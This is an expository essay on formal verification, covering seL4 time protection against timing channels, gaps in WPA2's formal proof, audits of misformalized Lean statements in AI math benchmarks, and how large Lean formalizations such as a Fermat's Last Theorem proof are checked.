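Timing channels arise when two programs take turns on a processor. If the first program fills the cache, it displaces the second program's data, and the second runs more slowly. The first can therefore send it information even though they share no memory. *Time Protection: the Missing OS Abstraction* (Ge et al., 2018) proposed that the operating system prevent this. The operating system gives each program its own part of the larger caches. It cannot divide the small caches and branch predictors inside a processor core, so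 it resets them before the other program starts. The reset takes longer when there is more data to write back, so the system also waits until a fixed time before continuing.

Ge and colleagues built this into an experimental version of seL4, but the processors they tested could not reset all the necessary state (Sison, 2026, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*). Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added a suitable instruction, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor (2022, *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*). According to Buckley and colleagues, the instruction requires 0.4% more silicon and takes no longer than clearing the core's main data cache.

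On this processor, Buckley and colleagues measured a channel through the kernel's code. One program either made a particular system call or did nothing, and another timed the same call. When both programs used the same copy of the kernel, the channel could carry 9.6 thousandths of a bit per attempt, or roughly one bit in 100 attempts. When each program had its own copy, the measured capacity fell to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, no more than sampling error would produce.

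Preparing a proof also exposed and removed a mistaken assumption behind the original design. Ge and colleagues had tried to put the cache into a known state by loading shared kernel data at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary memory accesses cannot guarantee this unless one knows how the processor chooses which data to remove from the cache, and manufacturers generally do not publish that.

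Buckley and colleagues use the set of all addresses that the kernel might touch, so they do not need to know the exact sequence of memory accesses. They prove that no timing information leaks for any sequence within this set, as long as the addresses stay inside the running program's part of memory and the kernel switches programs correctly. The proof still covers a more detailed version of the kernel that touches fewer addresses, so the approach should survive refinement. The result applies to a single processor core and to programs that are not allowed to communicate at all, and the researchers had not yet proved that seL4 meets its conditions.

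That work stopped when a grant ran out and restarted in 2025, according to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*. The work has been difficult because seL4's existing proofs often rely on memory reads changing nothing, while the new method recorded every address that the kernel read. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 places where proofs still failed after earlier repairs. The team now uses a fixed set of addresses and is proving that the kernel never holds a reference outside it. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) demonstrated a way to extend the accounting to more detailed versions of the kernel, but only on a small part of it. The proof for the abstract specification was still in progress in September 2026.

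Sison also describes a problem with one-way communication, where one program may send data to another through shared memory but must not learn anything in return. When the receiver reads the data, it can push other data out of the cache, and the sender can notice the resulting delay. In a 2025 thesis, Varun Sethu found that the kernel could close this channel by copying the data between separate areas of memory.

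### A protocol with a correct proof and a serious flaw

A model can also leave out ordinary steps of a protocol. WPA2 protects Wi-Fi connections, and its four-message handshake gives a device and an access point a shared encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof of the handshake. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could still decrypt WPA2 traffic without guessing the password.

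WPA2 encrypts each message with the key and a counter value that must not repeat while the key is in use. If the access point receives no confirmation that the device has installed the key, it resends the third handshake message, which makes the device install the same key again and reset the counter to zero. An attacker who blocks the confirmation can make the device reuse counter values, which exposes the encrypted messages. The attacker doesn't need to learn the key, so the attack doesn't contradict the theorem that the handshake gives the right parties a secret key.

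In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The model did not represent the properties of the encryption that later uses the key. It left out every counter except one for group messages, and represented this one as always increasing, although devices that follow the standard can reset it. It also represented each handshake as a straight sequence of steps, without the transitions that allow a reset.

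In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of the attack that evaded the first repairs, including both their own countermeasures and the one in the standard. Some exploited a power-saving mode that seemed irrelevant to security. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included repeated messages, counters and the power-saving mode, and pessimistically assumed that any reuse of a counter value gives the attacker the key. They proved that the keys stay secret with two of the proposed patches. When they removed the patches, the model reproduced the known attacks, which is good evidence that it was detailed enough, at least for attacks of this kind.

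Cremers and colleagues still leave out side channels and errors in individual products. One such error, the Kr00k vulnerability, made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending messages after a device had disconnected. Kr00k does not contradict their proof, which covers the protocol's design and not the chips.

### Whether the list of omissions gets shorter

Researchers have repeatedly extended the model behind constant-time programming to cover leaks it had left out. They added branches and memory accesses, then compilers, then speculative execution, but the model still did not cover the Hertzbleed attack. Reineke warns that future processors may introduce new leaks without violating any guarantee in the instruction set. Buckley and colleagues exclude physical channels such as heat, sound and electromagnetic radiation from their work. The seL4 team accepts that proofs about information flow "can never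 be absolute".

Hardware designers could agree to a contract that limits what their hardware leaks. Heiser, Klein and Murray argue in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that if hardware satisfies a suitable contract, it will be possible to prove that an operating system eliminates timing channels through caches and similar components. The contract would also make a newly discovered source of leakage a hardware bug. Today, such a source may violate no documented guarantee, and programmers have to work around it.

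The earlier repairs also remain useful. Branching on a secret is as unsafe after Spectre as before, and the constant-time rules still prevent the leaks they were introduced to stop. Time protection closes even undiscovered channels inside the core, because it resets everything there. But it would not stop Hertzbleed, in which a remote observer times a program's own response, because the kernel resets and waits only when it switches between programs.

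The list can therefore become short for a particular processor and a particular kind of observer. Researchers have come close to this for small open-source processors, but not for the commercial ones most people use. Even a complete contract about timing would not protect a device from someone who can measure its power use directly.

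## Audits of mathematical statements written for proof assistants

The proof of a theorem about numbers doesn't depend on a model of a machine or an attacker, so once a proof assistant accepts it, the main thing that can still be wrong is the statement. Researchers have audited several collections of formal statements, most of them used to test AI systems. The reported error rates range from a few percent to more than half.

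### What a formal statement contains

A theorem in Lean has a name, variables with their types, hypotheses and a conclusion:

```
theorem take_and_return (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : b - a + a = b := by
  sorry
```

Here a and b are natural numbers (ℕ), h is the hypothesis that a is no larger than b, and the conclusion is b − a + a = b. The word "sorry" is a placeholder for the missing proof. The statement also depends on definitions elsewhere, including that of the minus sign. Most of these definitions are in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

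The theorem needs the hypothesis h because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. In ordinary arithmetic, taking a away from b and adding it back always gives b, but 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 for Lean's natural numbers. Similarly, dividing by zero gives 0, and dividing natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. A formula in Lean can therefore look the same as one in a textbook but mean something different.

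As with program specifications, Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches its author's intended meaning. A misformalization is a formal statement that does not match the intended meaning of the informal one. *AIProver* (2026) presents an AI system that translates mathematical research into Lean and leaves the check for intended meaning to a separate judge.

### A definition that failed at zero

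*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large public collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, and gives several misformalizations together with their repairs. One concerns groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition. To measure a group's growth, mathematicians choose a finite set of generators and count the elements they can reach in at most n steps. The group has polynomial growth if some fixed power of n, times a constant, bounds this count. In simplified notation, the collection's definition was:

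```
1  There is a finite set S that generates the group,
2  and there are a real number C > 0 and a natural number d
3  such that for every natural number n,
4  growth(n) ≤ C × n^d.
```

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are fine, but line 3 is faulty because Lean's natural numbers include 0. In zero steps one can reach only the starting element, so growth(0) is 1. If d is positive, the right side of line 4 is 0 when n is 0, so the line requires 1 ≤ 0. Lean defines 0⁰ as 1, so if d is 0, the right side is C for every n and the group can have at most C elements.

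The definition therefore excluded every infinite group, even the integers, where at most n steps of +1 or −1 reach 2n + 1 numbers, which is no more than 3n for every n ≥ 1. Gromov's theorem, a deep result about all groups with polynomial growth, would have been reduced to an easy statement about finite groups. Contributors repaired the definition by changing "every natural number n" to "every n > 0".

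### The 291 repairs in Formal Conjectures

The collection's 7,559 statements include 1,642 open conjectures, 2,923 research problems that mathematicians have already solved, and 2,994 supporting statements, such as simple tests of definitions. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, also used the collection's statement. A statement written in advance stops a prover from choosing a convenient version, but any fault in it carries over to the result.

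By late 2026, contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them into three levels by how much the informal text contributed to the error. At the translation level, the informal text was accurate and explicit. At the underspecified level, it was accurate but left something out. At the source level, the informal text was not what its author intended.

| Level | Type | Number fixed | Example |
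|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced parenthesis put "= ∞" inside a limit instead of after it. |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's highest power. |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | A statement fixed a graph's vertices in advance, though the problem leaves them free. |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 (8%) | The source meant "for all sufficiently large N" but did not say so. |
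| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | A 1969 paper omitted "at most" from a condition that a 1968 paper had given in full. |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős Problem 728 lacked an upper bound. |

Semantic errors come from not knowing how Lean or its library represents something. In one case, a contributor used the library's notion of a partition to state that some subgroups cover a whole group. However, the library combines subgroups by taking the subgroup they generate, which can be larger than their union. For example, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, but neither set contains 1. Misrepresentation errors are simpler differences between the formal and informal statements, such as a missing hypothesis or a wrong quantifier.

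The two types account for 84% of the repairs, and the translation level as a whole accounts for 87%. Translation-level errors are good candidates for relocation because the informal statement was right and the formal one was wrong. The other 39 repairs involved a gap or mistake already in the informal text. The boundary is partly a matter of judgment. *Formal Conjectures* classifies one repair as an implicit convention because the text on a website had "subgraph" instead of "induced subgraph", but notes that it could equally be a reporting error, since the original paper had the right term.

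### Erdős Problem 978

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on the website erdosproblems.com. Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and cannot be factored. A number is m-power-free if it is not divisible by the m-th power of any prime. Erdős asked whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

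Several attempts to formalize this question showed that it needed more conditions. The revised version requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p there be some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n). A polynomial of degree 5 shows why the last condition matters:

```
f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8
```

With k = 5, the question is whether infinitely many values are free of cubes. Any five consecutive whole numbers include two consecutive even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Every value of f is therefore divisible by 2³, so the answer is no. This answers the question as originally worded for that polynomial, but it does not address the difficulty that interested Erdős. Experts tend to exclude such cases without mentioning them, but a formal statement has to exclude them explicitly.

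Here formalization revealed an error instead of introducing one, and it also improved the informal text. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the wording on the Erdős website is regularly clarified in response to such discoveries.

### An audit of 100 frozen statements

A count of repairs does not show how many errors remain. The maintainers had drawn 100 statements at random from an early release, excluding open conjectures, and frozen them so that AI systems' scores would stay comparable. They later audited all 100, using repairs already made in the main collection, manual checks, and checks by language models.

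The auditors found 14 unfaithful statements and describe this as a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were too strong to be proved as written. Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

The best system tested, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean, proved 68 of the 100 statements, and at most three of those proofs could have succeeded because the claim was weakened. That error is small when comparing AI systems, but the flaws matter more to a mathematician who wants to rely on one particular theorem, since that theorem could be among the 14.

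### Corrections to miniF2F and ProofNet

Errors had a much larger effect on miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, written in both English and Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems had no solution as written, for reasons such as missing brackets or a wrong library function. Many others had become too easy. For example, some competition questions ask for a value, but the Lean version gave it and required only a proof that it was correct.

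The researchers then tested complete systems, in which one AI model translates the English problem into Lean and another proves the translation. They scored the results in two ways, first counting every proof that Lean accepted, then giving no credit for proofs of greatly simplified problems. The best pair of models did as follows on the test half of the collection:

| Version of miniF2F | Every accepted proof counts | Simplified problems get no credit | Difference |
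|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% | 28.3 points |
| Corrected, simpler wording | 74.2% | 69.7% | 4.5 points |
| Corrected, competition wording | 65.6% | 61.5% | 4.1 points |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 40% to 70%, but the 40% does not match the best original score in the paper's own table. The same models produced all three rows of the table, so the improvement does not come from better models. For the simpler wording, the researchers also changed the English text, for instance by adding the answer wherever the Lean version included it, so part of the rise reflects easier questions. The competition wording requires the system to find the answer, and the score on it was still 12.3 points higher than on the original.

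Ospanov and colleagues also compared human judges with an automated one, in which a language model translated each Lean statement back into English and compared the result with the original problem. When a translation system called Herald had 128 attempts per problem, its success rate was 97.5% according to the automated judge and 62.7% according to people. With one attempt per problem, people accepted more translations than the language model did, 55.3% against 49.6% for Herald and 88.1% against 58.6% for another translator, Kimina.

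Automated judges can be too strict or too lenient, and repeated attempts make leniency a bigger problem. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3% of unfaithful translations. If all 128 attempts at a problem are unfaithful and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 98%.

The share of errors was smaller in ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 of its Lean 4 statements, or 31.8%. Researchers use these statements as reference answers. An automatic metric checks a new translation by searching for a proof that it is equivalent to the reference. If the reference is wrong, the metric rejects a correct translation and may accept one that repeats the mistake. Poiroux and colleagues corrected the references and checked each translation in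 their own experiments twice by hand.

### How two newer collections vetted their statements

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They took 50 statements from Formal Conjectures and produced the other 18 by autoformalization, meaning machine translation into a formal language. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, reviewed each machine translation against the original problem. Where Formal Conjectures offered several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. When a problem was not well-posed, Bloom picked a single question that captured its spirit, usually the hardest candidate.

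A program called Comparator then checks that a submitted proof is about exactly the trusted statement and that nobody has altered a definition it uses. This stops an AI system from substituting an easier theorem, but the result still depends on Bloom having read the problem correctly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's website, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, 2026.

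Bloom's choices matter because a single word can change the outcome. In an earlier project, an AI system attempted 353 statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the problem under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open.

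Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, used AI agents to review 200 statements, 140 of them copied or adapted from Formal Conjectures. One agent compared each statement with its source clause by clause, while another looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. After up to two rounds of repairs, both agents passed 139 statements, one agent found a minor problem in 38, and both found minor problems in 23. Neither reported a problem serious enough to require another repair. Standard automatic proof methods could not prove or refute any of the 200, which makes trivial errors less likely but gives little information about subtle ones.

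Yao and colleagues also dropped some candidates, including a version of Vaught's conjecture, which concerns how many essentially different countable structures can satisfy a given list of axioms. In the version they dropped, this number is either at most countably infinite or equal to the number of real numbers. If the continuum hypothesis is true, no size lies between these two, so this version holds trivially.

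Lean's axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, so the shortcut would not have produced a proof. But a disproof of this version would also have disproved the continuum hypothesis, which is impossible from those axioms if they are consistent, so an AI system told to prove or disprove the statement could not have disproved it. The reviewer had to know some set theory to notice this, because there was no missing hypothesis, wrong quantifier, or other usual sign of a misformalization that would have revealed it.

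### The test of Aristotle on Pólya and Szegő's problems

The benchmarks above mostly check statements before an AI system tries to prove them. If the system writes the statement itself, it can prove the wrong theorem without any sign of failure. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a March 2026 report by a GitHub user, describes a test of Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Aristotle produced a complete proof that Lean accepted for 97.6% of the problems (about 803), but only 67.3% of its formalizations (about 554) were faithful, so at least 249 of the proofs were of statements that did not match the problem.

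One example is the claim that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in exactly one way when they can go on both pans of a scale. Aristotle proved that there is a way but omitted the claim that there is only one. In two other examples, it proved helpful lemmas but never stated the main theorem. A reader would notice a missing theorem far more easily than a missing "exactly one", but the 67.3% figure does not distinguish between them.

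The report does not say who judged the formalizations. Three days earlier, the same user had published *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (2026), a note on a related test with 317 problems from the book. In that test, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read each problem, the book's solution and the translations by seven models, including its own, and gave a verdict on each translation. If the later test used the same method, its 67.3% is based on one language model's verdicts, without the human check that changed Herald's score so much.

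The earlier note gives other reasons for caution. The input for 64 of the 317 problems was corrupt, for example because scanning had garbled the text or paired a problem with the wrong solution. The judge also marked one translation only partly correct although, according to the note, it was mathematically equivalent to the problem. Counting missing answers as failures affected the results even more. GPT-5.4 scored 38.3% on 222 clean problems, but it returned nothing for 122 of them and was correct on 85 of the 100 it answered. Three days later, its reported score on the 823 problems was 85.2%.

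The second report also advertises the author's own translation service, with a score of 97.4%. Some of the errors it reports are still easy to confirm by hand. A sequence of points between 0 and 1 is evenly distributed if the share of points in each interval matches the interval's length. All seven models failed to formalize a problem about such sequences, most often because they computed the share by dividing natural numbers. If 30 of the first 100 points lie in an interval, the share should be 0.3, but natural-number division in Lean rounds 30/100 down to 0.

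### Questions that ask for a value

A question such as "which natural numbers have property P?" needs an answer as well as a proof. *Formal Conjectures* therefore used to write such questions with a blank for the solver to fill in:

```
Question:        { n : P(n) } = ____
Trivial answer:  { n : P(n) }
```

When a problem asks for a set, a solver can give a trivial answer by repeating the question's description of the set. Lean accepts this answer because any set equals itself. A solver can do the same when asked for the smallest n with property P, since "the smallest n with property P" is a valid expression for a number. In yes-or-no questions of the form "____ if and only if P", a solver can fill in the blank with P.

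The blank also let a solver's answer change the question, because Lean determines the type of number in an equation only after processing both sides. For "1/2 × 2 = ____", a solver could enter the fraction 1, or it could enter the natural number 0, which would make Lean round 1/2 down to 0 and accept the equation as true. The project now declares the type of the answer separately, before the solver supplies a value.

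That repair does not exclude restatements. Yao and colleagues exclude them for yes-or-no questions by accepting only the literal words "True" and "False". Adamczewski and Bloom faced a question whose answer is a number, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. It asks how many colors one needs to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has three conjectures, one for each value.

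These methods work when there is a short list of possible answers. If the answer is a set or a function, no formal rule cleanly separates a solution from a restatement of the question. A formula that simplifies the question slightly may be a useful result or just the same question reworded. The guide to *Formal Conjectures* says that whether an answer is mathematically meaningful is outside the project's scope, so this part of the specification is deliberately weak.

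### What the percentages measure

Each percentage is the share of statements that a particular judge found faithful, or unfaithful, at a particular stage. The judges applied different standards. The miniF2F figure of more than half includes problems that were correct but too easy, and some where the mistake was in the English text. Seven of the 14 statements in the frozen set were no easier than intended.

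The measured accuracy of a translation system can depend heavily on which problems are tested and how many translations of each are counted. *Euclean* (2026) reports a test in which graduate students checked machine translations of 180 geometry problems, drawn at random from those with a difficulty score of at least 4. The first translation was faithful for 48.9% of the problems overall, but for only 20% of the hardest group. At least one of five translations was faithful for 73.3% of the problems, though someone would still have had to pick it out.

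Statements also improve as people review them. In OpenFrontiers, 22 of the 200 statements needed at least one round of repairs, and afterwards the reviewers found nothing that had to be fixed. Many of these statements had already passed a review at Formal Conjectures. An audit could have reported that 11% of the statements needed repair if done before the repairs, or 0% if done after. The figures for Aristotle and *Euclean* are for new machine output that nobody had repaired.

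Even within Formal Conjectures, two simple estimates of the error rate disagree. Dividing the 291 repairs by the 7,559 statements gives 3.8%, but this counts only errors that someone has found. The audit of 100 statements gives 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 22%. That sample was random but contained no open conjectures, and 43 of its statements were simple tests or basic facts about definitions, which nearly always come with a proof. The rate for open conjectures could be quite different, and their faults are harder to find because nobody has yet worked through a proof.

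## How large formalization projects review statements and definitions

When a proof assistant has accepted a proof of several million lines, a person who wants to know what it proves needs to read only the final statement, every definition that the statement uses (directly or through other definitions), and the list of axioms. For some famous theorems this takes a few minutes, but for others it means reading thousands of lines. Dillies (2025) recommends checking the statement and its definitions first when assessing a purported Lean proof.

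### Reading one theorem's dependencies

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. In Lean it can look like this:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0)
    (hn : n > 2) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows that the statement is false without the hypotheses ha, hb and hc, because a, b and c can then all be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

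The reader then follows each symbol to its definition. The power a ^ n is 1 when n is 0, and increasing n by one multiplies the power by a. This leads to the definitions of multiplication, addition, and finally the natural numbers. These all come with Lean or Mathlib, so most readers will trust them, but readers still have to check that nothing in the project has replaced them. Loreaux and Ballard (2023) joked about a "proof" of Fermat's theorem in which one extra line, somewhere in 500 files, makes every power equal to 1, so that the theorem's unchanged text means only that 1 + 1 ≠ 1.

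Lean can also list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three: the axiom of choice, a rule that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. If a proof contains a leftover "sorry" or assumes Fermat's theorem as an axiom, the list shows it.

The known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses elliptic curves and modular forms, but someone checking what a Lean version proves can skip their definitions. If someone defined "modular form" wrongly and Lean still accepted the whole proof, the theorem would still hold, because its statement does not mention modular forms. The mistake would matter only to people who wanted to reuse a lemma about modular forms, and they would have to read the definitions behind that lemma.

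Other theorems have definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard gives two examples on Xena:

| Statement | Definitions to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | none |
| Hodge conjecture | part of over 10,000 lines of supporting code |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines, among more than 250,000 that the statement's file imports |

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups. Buzzard considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement to be the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

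This evidence only helps rule out definitions that leave groups off the list. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had left out a sporadic group, the statement would be false and the proof should have failed. A definition that let in extra groups would make the statement weaker than intended and easier to prove.

The formal theorem may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could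 easily have assumed that it did.

### The Kepler conjecture and its audit

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but the referees could not fully check its computer calculations. Hales then led Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, which finished in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The final statement is short. In words:

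```
Packing:    a set V of points in space, any two at least 2 apart.
Statement:  for every packing V there is a number c such that,
            for every r ≥ 1, at most π r³/√18 + c r² points of V
            lie within distance r of the origin.
```

The statement does not contain the word "density", so a reader has to work out the connection. The points are the centers of balls of radius 1. A ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of one of these, so dividing the number of points by r³ gives roughly the share of space that the balls fill. This share is at most π/√18, about 74%, plus c/r, which shrinks toward zero as r grows. The c/r term allows for balls near the edge.

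*Flyspecking Flyspeck* (Mark Adams, 2014) describes how to audit the Flyspeck project. An auditor runs the proof scripts, reads the definitions behind the final theorem and looks for added axioms. Adams also wanted auditors to assume that the proof's author might be malicious, since a proof assistant can display a formula in a misleading way. Adams proposed porting the proof to HOL Zero, a proof assistant designed with this danger in mind. Flyspeck used HOL Light for most of the proof and Isabelle to classify certain graphs. The HOL Light proof assumes this classification, so an auditor also has to compare how it is stated in the two systems.

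### Definitions in the Liquid Tensor Experiment and Mathlib

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of his and Dustin Clausen's theorem about "liquid" vector spaces. He considered the theorem very important but still had some doubts about the proof. A group led by Johan Commelin finished the Lean version in July 2022. Its final statement takes only a few lines, but the symbols in it stand for objects that take a lot of code to define.

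The group therefore added a folder of examples, which are Lean proofs of familiar facts about the definitions. One example proves that Lean's real numbers are a complete ordered field. There is essentially only one such field, so a reader does not need to study how Lean constructs the numbers. Other examples calculate Ext groups, which appear in the theorem's conclusion, in simple cases with known answers. These calculations are weaker evidence because a wrong definition could still give the right answers in those cases, but they let mathematicians who cannot read the underlying code compare its results with what they know.

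Projects and individual mathematicians now build on Mathlib, which, according to Hales, has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors. Anyone can propose a change. Reviewers discuss it in public, and a maintainer has to approve it before it is added. Reviewers expect a new definition to have a written explanation and some basic lemmas, which serve much the same purpose as the Liquid Tensor examples.

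Reuse also tests Mathlib's definitions, but unevenly. Many proofs depend on the definition of powers of natural numbers, while a specialized definition that only two or three theorems use has been tested far less, even though it passed the same review.

### Reviewing statements that nobody has proved

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* cannot count on a proof to expose a mistake in how an open problem is formalized. A person reviews each contribution, and the collection also has 2,144 test statements and 608 supporting lemmas. A test could have exposed the faulty definition of polynomial growth. A contributor who tried to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have failed, although the proof should take only a few lines.

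The project has also had an outside audit, and people run AI provers on the statements to look for suspiciously easy proofs or disproofs. When a prover settled a famous conjecture in a minute, the most likely reason used to be a missing hypothesis. This inference is less reliable now that AI systems solve real open problems, sometimes with short answers. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for instance, can be verified very quickly. An easy result is still a good reason to reread the statement, but it is no longer enough to show that the statement is wrong.

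### A misstated lemma about prime numbers

The PrimeNumberTheorem+ project formalizes the prime number theorem and related results. The theorem describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the project's blueprint as a map of the formalized statements and how they depend on one another. The blueprint lets volunteers, and increasingly AI systems, prove one statement at a time.

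In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao asked for a proof of one inequality from the project. AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, quickly supplied it. Another contributor then noticed that the Lean statement divided natural numbers where it should have divided real numbers:

```
Intended:  n^(3/2)        for n = 100:  1,000
In Lean:   n^(3/2) = n^1  for n = 100:    100
```

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated the written inequality into Lean. Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that the translation passed Lean's type check and "looked" right, and that he had not reviewed it carefully enough. AlphaProof simply returned a proof, whereas a person proving the inequality might have noticed that it was strangely easy or oddly stated.

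Tao called this a minor speed bump, because someone would eventually have tried to use the lemma in the next step and found that it was not what that step needed. The contributors repaired the statement, removed the old proof and asked for a new one. Tao added, however, that later steps expose such mistakes only if the project's final theorems are stated correctly. No later step tests a final theorem, which in this respect is like the outermost requirement of a system.

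### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formalization has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents wrote the statements of all the intermediate theorems, 29,511 of which the final proof uses.

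Other agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, a lemma passed one agent's review, but another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about in words. Later that day, an agent rechecked a lemma it had approved and found that its own argument was wrong. Such errors could waste days of work, but they did not threaten the final theorem, because Lean should reject any proof of a false lemma.

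The way the agents shared their work also created a risk of circular proofs. Their platform checked each proof separately and assumed that the lemmas it cited were true. If the proof of lemma A used lemma B and the proof of B used A, both proofs would pass even if the lemmas were false. A final check therefore recompiled everything, compared every proof with the statement it was supposed to prove, and looked for circular dependencies.

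Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that a comparison tool matched its statement to Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. He then confirmed that it proves Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone. Nearly all the difficulty was in running the check, since the statement takes only a minute to read.

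### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper. Mathematicians could not begin by reading the argument, so their assessment depended on the machine checks and the statement.

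The statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before. In words:

```
For every complex number s:
  if ζ(s) = 0,
  and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n,
  and s ≠ 1,
  then the real part of s is 1/2.
```

Since n can be 0, the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. The fraction 1/2 has its usual value because the real part of s is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib sets the value at 1 to about −0.98, which is not zero, so this condition doesn't change the statement.

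A reader still has to check the definition of ζ. If the real part of s is greater than 1, then ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., but the zeros are all where this sum does not converge. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the sum wherever the real part exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable at every complex number except 1. Only one function has both properties (apart from its value at 1), so a reader can check these two theorems and skip the more complicated construction.

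The release also contains four other theorems, which cover Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of ζ. Their statements were new. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files out of 175,187 contain everything the release claims. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through those claims clause by clause, and points out that some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. One of them is:

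```
L(s) = (1 − 3^(−s)) × ζ(s)
```

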